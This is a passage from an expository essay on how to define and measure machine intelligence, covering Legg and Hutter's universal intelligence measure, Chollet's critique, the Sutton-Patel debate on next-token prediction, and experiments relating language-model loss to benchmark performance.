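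The environment also has to respond to what the model does. A program may crash after the model changes it, and the model then has to deal with the error, whereas a book stays the same whatever its reader expects. Legg and Hutter criticized tests made of fixed problems on these grounds, writing in *Universal Intelligence* that "Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator!"

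Finally, the goal-based definition requires measuring performance across many different environments. The formula adds up results from all of them, and an impressive conversation is a good result in only one. So the definition neither rules out LLMs nor guarantees that they count as intelligent.

### A definition nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to show that no shorter program describes the same environment, but no general method can tell us whether a program that is still running will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

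Legg and Hutter reply in *Universal Intelligence* that a definition is different from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no regularity that would allow it to be compressed, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. But if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. It seems better to keep the ideal definition and admit that the tests are fallible, though Bridgman would have disagreed.

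A practical test could generate many environments at random, run the agent in each and combine the results. Legg and Hutter suggest making the weights computable by using a complexity measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and offers an approximation.

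### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes many lines to describe in most programming languages, but only one in a language with a built-in chess command. In the formula, the "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs, plays the role of the language. Swapping the lengths in the toy case amounts to changing this machine.

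Legg and Hutter knew about the problem but expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. A standard theorem shows that changing machines alters any description length by at most about c bits, where c is the fixed length of a program that translates between the two machines. But c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c, and in the toy case, three bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

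Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the problem can be much worse. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ when it and the formula use the same reference machine. It has to begin with some action, such as going left. In one possible environment, going left first means no reward ever again, and any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this one environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that always goes right scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

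Prediction suffers less from this problem. A predictor with a bad starting assumption finds out what came next whether it guessed right or wrong, so the choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent whose bad starting assumption leads it to avoid an action never sees the result of that action, so it may never correct the assumption.

Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines can simulate each other, but proved that his method gives no answer. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

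A tester can avoid the contrived cases by choosing a limited set of environments and publishing the weights. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still works with a smaller set. The result is no longer universal, but other people can check whether different environments or weights would change the ranking.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring only what a system can do. He divided Legg and Hutter's sentence into a part about skill ("achieve goals") and a part about generality ("in a wide range of environments"). He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born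 knowing the game, but a chess program may play well because its programmers were skilled.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His measure takes into account the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalize to them, what the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

Suppose two systems play a new card game. One has trained on ten million similar games and wins 90 per cent of the time. The other had never seen a card game before, and wins 80 per cent of the time after an afternoon's practice. The first collects more reward, so it scores higher on Legg and Hutter's formula, but Chollet would probably be more impressed by the second. The formula rewards fast learning during the test, because a slow learner collects less reward while it learns, but it doesn't penalize learning that happened before the test.

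Legg and Hutter defend a similar choice about computing power. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller, so efficiency is not part of intelligence. Chen and colleagues make the same point about time, using the example of a chess master who plays equally well whether learning took one year or ten. By contrast, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

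In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it. This seems right, since a mathematician who learned slowly but now proves difficult theorems is intelligent by most people's standards.

The disagreement matters for LLMs because they are trained on far more text than any person could read. It matters less when the tasks are new, since developers can't prepare a system for a task that nobody anticipated. Anyone who uses the goal-based definition therefore has a reason to follow Gignac and Szodorai's advice and test systems on novel tasks.

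### One number or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the goals and environments but reject the single score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a broader range of them. But they see no way to sort all possible goals and environments into types and weigh them against each other without being arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give a very different number.

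One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the toy case, an agent that scores 0.7 in all three environments beats B whatever the weights are, while A and B remain unranked. However, Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent beats another in this way. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly the choice it makes and punishes the alternative. So even this ranking requires someone to decide which environments matter.

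When judging intelligence, people tend to pick environments that suit humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space. It would be unfair to judge a language model by how it copes in a desert without a power source, just as it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge humans by their echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. For example, a change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make an image classifier confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes from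 this that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, they argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in humans.

Legg and Hutter still favor a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, places AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence with a theoretically optimal agent at the end.

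Much of this dispute depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. If systems that do well at one task nearly always do well at the others, an average loses little information and changing the weights rarely changes the ranking. If the abilities are mostly unrelated, the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Researchers can measure this for a given group of systems and tasks, using the kind of correlations Boring used. But abilities that are correlated in people may not be in LLMs, and the correlations found in LLMs may not hold for systems with a different design.

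### Whose goals?

"The ability to achieve goals" could refer to goals that other people set or to one's own. A taxi driver achieves other people's goals by taking passengers where they ask to go, and might achieve a personal goal by going to the beach on a day off.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition leaves open where the goals come from, so they could come from a user's request to an LLM as well as from an animal's or a person's own projects. Chen and colleagues' example of the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted, suggests that a system could be intelligent without having any projects.

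Legg and Hutter's formula requires only goals that come from outside the agent. It would stop working if agents could set their own rewards. The perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs.

The agent has to pursue the goal it receives. A cat that doesn't care about treats will score as badly as a cat that can't work out how to get them, so a low score may show indifference rather than inability. A base model's low score is ambiguous in the same way, because the model continues a document whether or not this earns a reward.

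An oracle can do well in environments that consist of a single question. In a longer task, someone has to repeatedly ask the oracle what to do next and carry out the answer. A harness does this for an LLM, so a system that only responds to text can still be part of an agent that works for hours without a person prompting it.

Long tasks also require goals that nobody spelled out. Someone who asks an assistant to organize a conference does not list every email to send or every problem to solve along the way. *Universal Intelligence* quotes a definition by J. S. Albus, which Legg and Hutter consider especially close to theirs, that defines success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. The objection that an oracle cannot form new goals therefore has some force, because a system that could not form subgoals would fail in many environments. But the ultimate goal can still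 come from someone else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that an AI system's makers impose its goals, and they count this among the things that make its intelligence strange, but they do not deny that the system is intelligent.

### Judging definitions by their use

No experiment could show that Legg and Hutter's definition is true and Chollet's is false. Pragmatist philosophers such as William James would compare the definitions by what people can do with them. Chemists already do this with acids. They define an acid as something that gives away a proton or as something that accepts a pair of electrons, depending on which definition helps with the reaction they are studying.

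Legg and Hutter defend their definition partly by arguing that an agent with a high score would be powerful and useful whether or not anyone called it intelligent. Other definitions suit other purposes. A company that wants to automate its bookkeeping needs to know whether a system can do bookkeeping now, and may not care how much training this took. Someone who wants to know how the system would handle an unprecedented emergency has more reason to care about Chollet's measure. A tester looking for dangerous weaknesses would do well to expect strange intelligence, and not to assume that a system that passes difficult tests will pass easy ones.

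Under this approach, developers may judge the most useful definition to be the one that makes their product look best. It helps to state the purpose before seeing the results and to check whether the definition leads to correct predictions. If systems with high scores keep failing at the tasks the scores were supposed to predict, the definition is not useful for that purpose.

Defining intelligence as whatever LLMs display does badly by this standard, because the definition can't be used to predict how an LLM will handle a new situation. Under the goal-based definition, a model could predict text better or give answers people like more without being more intelligent, since it may be no better at achieving goals. Researchers can test this by putting models in environments that respond to their actions and comparing the rewards they earn.

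## Next-token prediction: what the objective rewards

A base model learns only by predicting the next token in existing text, so any ability it has to achieve goals must come from learning to predict well.

### The loss formula

For a text with tokens t₁ to t_N, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the results for all N tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303 nats, and the loss is their average, 1.03.

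The formula rewards honest probabilities. Suppose the text is a record of fair coin tosses. A model that gives heads and tails 0.5 each pays 0.693 nats per toss. A model that always gives heads 0.9 pays only 0.105 when heads comes up but 2.303 when tails does, for an average of 1.204. In general,

expected loss = H(q) + D(q ‖ p)

where q stands for the true probabilities, H(q) measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and D(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For the overconfident model, these terms are 0.693 and 0.511. Training can reduce only the second term, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

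A perfect predictor of human text would assign the correct probability to each possible next word, given everything written so far, but it could not always identify the actual next word. This requires knowledge of grammar and the world, and of who is probably writing and what that person believes. The loss rewards knowledge of the truth only when it helps to predict what people wrote. For example, if a pupil's geography test has been full of mistakes, a perfect predictor might assign a higher probability to "Sydney" than to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is".

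### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did. This counts against the argument, made by some people, that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

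Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports that a reaction yielded 83 per cent of the expected product only had to weigh it, but predicting that number from the description of the method requires understanding the reaction. Or imagine a web page where each line gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The author chose the primes and multiplied them, which takes a computer almost no time. The predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently on an ordinary computer if the number has many hundreds of digits.

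Even mistakes can be hard to predict. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will easily write 52 − 38 = 26, but to predict the 26, someone has to work out the pupil's faulty rule from earlier answers.

This is a good argument against a ceiling at human level, but it concerns what a perfect score would require, not what training produces. The objective can reward an ability that the model never learns. For example, factoring huge numbers would lower a model's loss on very few pages, so a network of limited size gains more by learning common patterns. Treating people's slips as random also adds little to its loss.

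A model that can predict expert writing also won't necessarily produce it. If a base model continues a weak student's essay, good prediction means writing more of a weak essay. The model may have the knowledge to write a better one, but the loss rewards likely continuations regardless of their quality.

### Is intelligence the same as prediction?

Some researchers treat prediction as the core of intelligence, inspired partly by the theory that the brain's main function is to predict sensory input and correct its own errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at any level of description where an LLM is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data. If so, calling LLMs predictors doesn't show that they lack anything people have. But the theory of the brain is far from established. The computer scientist David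 Gamez, who himself defines intelligence by prediction, admits that there is little evidence for it.

In *P*, Gamez (2025) proposes a measure of intelligence based on the hypothesis that prediction is its most important component. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to adjust for how complex the predictions and the environment are. He tried it on an agent in a virtual maze and on another that predicted series of data. He hopes that such a measure will eventually place humans, animals and AI systems on one scale. Many IQ questions fit this idea because they require predicting the next number or shape in a sequence.

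Gamez argued against goal-based measures earlier, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. If two agents both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it, a goal-based measure would rate the strong one as more intelligent. He also points out that many human goals, such as drinking beer and watching Netflix, take little intelligence, and that clever people often choose goals they are less likely to achieve. An AI system could also set itself trivial goals or increase its own reward.

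Most of these problems have a solution within the goal-based definition. Legg and Hutter already rule out rewards that agents set for themselves, so no agent can score well by choosing an easy goal. The agent only chooses actions, so a tester can treat the muscles as part of the environment and give both agents the same body.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* reports a stronger claim by Gamez, that an AI system's ability to predict is equivalent to its ability to achieve goals. This makes sense for a system with one fixed goal. For example, a program that labels X-rays as showing broken or unbroken bones has the goal of predicting the correct label, so a more accurate program achieves its goal more often by definition.

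The equivalence is doubtful for a system with many goals. Suppose one forecaster is right about traffic 90 per cent of the time and about the weather 60 per cent of the time, while another has these figures reversed. Both are right 75 per cent of the time on average, but a delivery driver is better off with the first and a farmer with the second. We could give more weight to the predictions that matter more, but we would then have to decide which goals matter, and the prediction measure was supposed to avoid that decision.

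The same paper defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It supports the second condition by comparing two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence were predictive accuracy alone, they would be equally intelligent, and a weather-forecasting system might be more intelligent than either. Since "benefit" requires some standard of better and worse, this is close to a goal-based definition, with the extra condition that success has to come from prediction.

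### Sutton and Patel on what LLMs lack

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs are a dead end. He debated this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

Patel suggested that a system would probably have to build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replied that people have a model of the world, and that LLMs only mimic people. In his view, LLMs "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but cannot predict what will happen.

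Sutton also thinks that LLMs have no goal. He accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which makes goals essential. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the goal, Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them. Without a goal, he argued, nothing makes one reply better than another. He concluded that an LLM can't have prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, and the LLM framework has no truth to check it against.

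Patel's best reply was that a model trained on text is a good starting point for learning from experience, because it already gets some answers right. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose only one program of 100 tokens passes a test, and a model chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of success is about 1 in 10^470, so training that rewards only correct programs would never find one to reward. If next-token training raises the chance to 1 in 100, a few hundred attempts are enough to start learning. Patel also argued that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of getting mathematical problems right.

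Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting and seeing what happens. He also said an LLM is never really surprised, since it does not change when something unexpected occurs. Patel answered that models do adjust within a conversation, for example by abandoning a wrong approach to a problem and trying another. They agreed that a human-level system would have to keep learning on the job, as a new employee does.

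Sutton is right that next-token training does not reward influencing anything. But his distinction between predicting what people say and predicting what happens is less sharp than he suggests. A programmer's log contains commands followed by the computer's responses, and a scientific paper describes an experiment and then its result, so predicting the text requires predicting an event. Sutton's objection about goals applies mainly to base models, because outcome training defines success by a result. His concession about proofs covers one case of outcome training.

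Part of the disagreement is about which abilities count. Sutton thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel is more interested in what allowed humans, but no other animal, to reach the moon. Someone who shares Sutton's view will give little weight to a gold medal in mathematics.

### What turns a predictor into an agent

AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, shows what a predictor needs in order to pursue goals. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes Hutter's theory as an extension of Ray Solomonoff's work on universal induction. IEET's *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* explains that Solomonoff's theory describes an agent that predicts at least as well as any other computational agent, while Hutter's describes one that collects reward at least as well as any other.

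The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about where its data come from. Each starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its description length, and gains weight when it predicts well. Let ξ(e | h, a) be the resulting probability of observing e after history h and action a, where e includes the reward. Solomonoff's original predictor only watches, so its formula has no a. AIXI adds a rule for choosing the action:

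V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [r(e) + V(hae)]

Here r(e) is the reward in e, hae is the history after the new action and observation, and V is zero after the last round. AIXI considers each possible action, predicts the results, works out the best response to each result, and repeats this until the last round. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.3. The right lever is equally likely to give 0.5 both times or nothing both times. A perfect predictor would predict an average reward of 0.25 from the right lever in the first round, which is less than 0.3, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will pull left twice and collect 0.6. AIXI also takes its next action into account. If it pulls right and gets 0.5, it can pull right again for a total of 1. If it gets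 nothing, it can switch to the left lever and still get 0.3. The average total is 0.65, so AIXI pulls right first.

Both agents have the same predictions, but one uses them better. AIXI therefore needs a reward and a search through possible actions as well as prediction. With ten possible actions in each of 20 rounds, the search has to cover 10^20 sequences of actions, even before allowing for different observations. An accurate predictor could still be a poor agent because it can't search well enough.

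### Capable agents must contain a predictive model

Sutton denied that LLMs have a world model. Researchers use this term inconsistently, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, applying it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Here it means an internal representation that a system can use to predict what would happen under different actions, which is close to what Sutton meant.

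Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have one. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps, such as reaching one state, then another, then performing a certain action. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

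|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a vending machine delivers a drink when someone presses the button. We tell the agent that it will press the button 100 times and must choose its goal in advance, either getting more than k drinks or getting at most k. If a capable agent chooses "more than k" until k reaches about 70 and then switches, we can infer that the machine probably works about 70 per cent of the time, even if the agent never stated this probability.

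For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 steps, and 0.0075 for 10,001 steps. So agents that achieve longer goals must contain more accurate models. Those models may still be inaccurate about rare events. If P is 0.001, the maximum error for 101 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times P.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. For example, someone can pick the better of two buttons without knowing how often either works.

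They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average.

LLM agents do not fit the original assumptions exactly, because they choose tokens partly at random and see only what appears in their text, not the full state of a computer or a company. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, to environments that are only partly visible, and to less general agents. If an LLM agent could reliably achieve long and varied goals in some environment, this would be a strong reason to think it contains a predictive model of that environment, even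 though its training began with imitating people.

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that achieving goals requires prediction, but it leaves open whether training a system to predict will make it good at achieving goals. They note that an agent could learn a world model and still fail because it plans badly. Similarly, most people can predict exactly what a Rubik's cube will look like after any turn, but few can find the sequence of turns that solves it without learning a method.

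### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A good predictor may act badly for another reason. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from many recordings of the expert that don't show how the expert knew.

The model is a very good predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. If the model has to choose instead, it imitates the expert by opening each box half the time. When it opens box 1, it applies the same inference to its own choice and becomes certain that it will find the prize, even though it has a 50 per cent chance of finding a frog.

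The mistake is to treat an action as if it were an observation. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the box opened, the model uses

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

which is correct when the expert chooses, because the choice depends on θ. When the model chooses without knowing θ, its choice provides no information, so the correct formula is P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). The "do" marks an action that someone performs rather than one that they observe.

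Later observations don't always correct the mistake. In another example, a machine has five levers, of which the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model starts by giving each lever a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if lever 3 is not the best, so this counts against it. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best, and the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds in favour of lever 3, raising its probability from 20 to 33 per cent. The loss is the only real evidence, and should have lowered the probability to about 8 per cent.

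Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for such a model. In one run, it pulled lever 3 almost every time and won only five times. In another, it mostly pulled lever 2. It settled on the best lever, lever 1, only in the remaining run. When they corrected the formula, the model tried more levers at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

A base model could mistakenly treat its own guess as evidence. People who write "The answer is 42" usually have some reason for it, so in ordinary documents the sentence is evidence that the answer is 42. If a model writes the sentence as a guess and then continues the document, it may go on as if someone had worked out the answer.

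Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem disappears when nothing relevant is hidden from the model, and that it may be negligible when the model's observations are informative enough. They also describe a form of training that avoids it. The model acts, an expert who can see the hidden facts reveals what the right action would have been, and training penalizes the model according to the probability it gave that action. But this requires an expert who can respond to the model's own actions, which a fixed collection of text can't provide. Outcome training may also help, because the model then writes its own attempts and isn't rewarded for a confident guess that turns out to be wrong.

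### Small changes in loss and large changes in success

The loss is an average over all tokens, but a few of them can decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a model writes a solution with 1,000 tokens. One token, perhaps a minus sign, decides whether the solution is correct, and the model gets everything else right. If it gives the correct sign a probability of 0.9, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If this probability falls to 0.1, it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but the loss on a correct solution rises by only

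(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0022 nats per token

A change in style can have the same effect on the loss. Suppose the solution contains ten places where the author could have written "so" or "thus", and the model's probability for the author's choice falls from 0.5 to 0.4 each time. This adds 10 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 2.2 nats to the loss, about as much as the wrong sign, but does not affect whether the solution is correct.

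So two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do, though the example does not show that they usually will. Training rewards the model for learning the right sign, and a model that improves on one deciding token may well improve on many others. Lower loss could therefore go with better performance in practice, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

Critics of LLMs also argue that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each token right, and one wrong token ruins the answer, its chance of producing a correct 1,000-token answer is 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37. For 10,000 tokens, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. By this argument, even a very accurate predictor would be useless for long tasks.

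The calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that the model can never correct one. The first assumption is too strong for most text, where many different words would do. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens matter, the chance of success is 0.999^20, or 98 per cent. Patel observes that models abandon a wrong approach and start again, which counts against the second assumption. If a model corrects nine out of ten errors, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1 in 1,000 tokens to 1 in 10,000, and its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a fatal error rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

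Next-token training probably does little to encourage such repairs, because authors usually delete their false starts before publishing. A model that treats its own earlier sentences as evidence is also less likely to detect errors in them. Outcome training rewards a model for recovering from a mistake, as long as the final answer is correct, and a harness can help by running a program and returning the error message. But these methods work only if the mistake can still be corrected, and an agent that has emailed the wrong person may be unable to undo it even if it detects the mistake immediately.

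## Next-token prediction: what experiments have measured

The loss formula allows two models to predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do. Experiments can show how often this happens and whether better predictors usually do better at other tasks.

### People lose to small models

In 2022, even small language models predicted text better than people did. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess passages from web pages one token at a time, showing them the correct token after each guess. The participants got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right. On the same text, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56 per cent right. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped.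 The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Some of the gap may arise because tokens can be fragments of words, and people don't naturally think in fragments. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, although this also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

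The loss depends on probabilities rather than on a single best guess, but nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, 54 people compared two tokens at a time, one from the original text and one from OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and stated how likely each was. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from these answers that people predict worse than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough because some players found the scoring confusing and people are often bad at stating exact probabilities.

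People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. The researchers assumed this without measuring it, but few people who used GPT-2 would disagree. Predicting text can be harder than writing it, since a writer needs only one good way to continue. So when people are compared with LLMs, skill at prediction does not indicate writing ability, and there is little reason to expect it to indicate the ability to achieve goals either. It might still do so when LLMs are compared with each other, since they all learn in much the same way.

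### Compression and test scores

The best evidence for tracking comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured prediction by how well a model could compress text. A program can shorten a file by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, so a model with a lower loss produces a smaller file. Since different models cut text into different tokens, the researchers counted bits per character:

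BPC = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where T is the number of characters. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits, and if tokens have four characters on average, this makes 0.72 bits per character.

The study tested 31 base models from many organizations on 12 benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed problems, covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, the models also compressed roughly 100 million characters or more of matching text, taken from web pages, program code or mathematical papers. The researchers chose recent texts, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Across all three areas, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a falling line. A line fitted to the points predicted a model's average score with a typical error of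 about 3 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that better prediction correlated with higher test scores across the models of the time. But the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, such as when the researchers compared compression of web pages with mathematics scores. So it matters what a model predicts well, as it did for the forecasters of traffic and weather.

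Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks than expected from their compression. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had seen problems from the benchmarks in training, so they excluded the models when fitting the line. If they were right, compression was the more trustworthy measure here, because seeing the answers had raised the test scores. But dropping models that don't fit will improve the fit, so it needs to be justified by independent evidence, which Huang and colleagues provided.

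A larger limitation is that the paper cites Legg and Hutter's definition but tests models on fixed questions. None of the benchmarks required a model to act, observe the result and act again. The study also excluded preference-tuned models, because they are no longer optimized to predict arbitrary text.

A follow-up on program code found a less tidy relation. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the original method on newer coding models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were unfair to some base models, which often solved a problem in the wrong format or wrote nothing usable. They therefore gave every model a little extra training on how to format answers, using 4,995 examples. They also added more programming languages and tasks, such as explaining and repairing code. The correlation returned, at about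 −0.96, but with the logarithm of the score:

ln C = a − b × BPC

where C is the combined score and a and b are constants. On this curve, equal improvements in compression multiply the score by equal amounts. If saving 0.1 bits per character raises the score from 20 to 30, saving another 0.1 raises it to 45. A small difference in loss would then matter more among good predictors than among bad ones.

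Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing several fits, which is a reason not to treat the curve as a law. Individual tasks fitted less closely than the combined score, and code repair was among the most erratic. A model's compression therefore tells us less about its ability to repair code than the correlation of −0.96 suggests.

### Lower loss without better results

Averages over many tests can hide tasks on which better prediction doesn't help. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of models of various sizes. On 18 of them (39 per cent), the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, the scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss fell.

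Of these 61 per cent of tasks, only those on which scores fell are clear counterexamples to the link between prediction and ability. A sudden jump in scores is hard to forecast from small models, but the better predictors still end up with the higher scores. Some irregular results may also reflect the experiments more than the models. For example, one reading test showed no trend in a second study because the models' losses were too similar.

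The choice of text for measuring loss caused a more serious problem. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections of text, using a conversational question-answering test. One collection seemed to give better test results for the same loss when they measured loss on web pages, but the other did when they measured it on program code. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, but this may not help it follow a conversation.

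The relation between loss and abilities may be more reliable if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. The 2026 paper relies on this result without testing it. If the result holds, a developer who lowers the loss by training a bigger model on the same data can expect better abilities, but one who changes the data can't infer that from the loss alone.

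Models trained on the same data can have nearly equal loss but unequal abilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, partly with sentences from an artificial grammar. Because they had written the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Their networks learned to fill in a missing token in the middle of a sentence, which is slightly different from predicting the next one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict hidden grammatical categories from each network's internal activity.

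| Network | Loss | Task A, % correct | Task B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil other uses | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct probabilities and nothing else | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The last row describes a hypothetical network whose internal activity consists only of the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues call it a look-up table, but it differs from the machine philosophers discuss, which stores a reply to every input.

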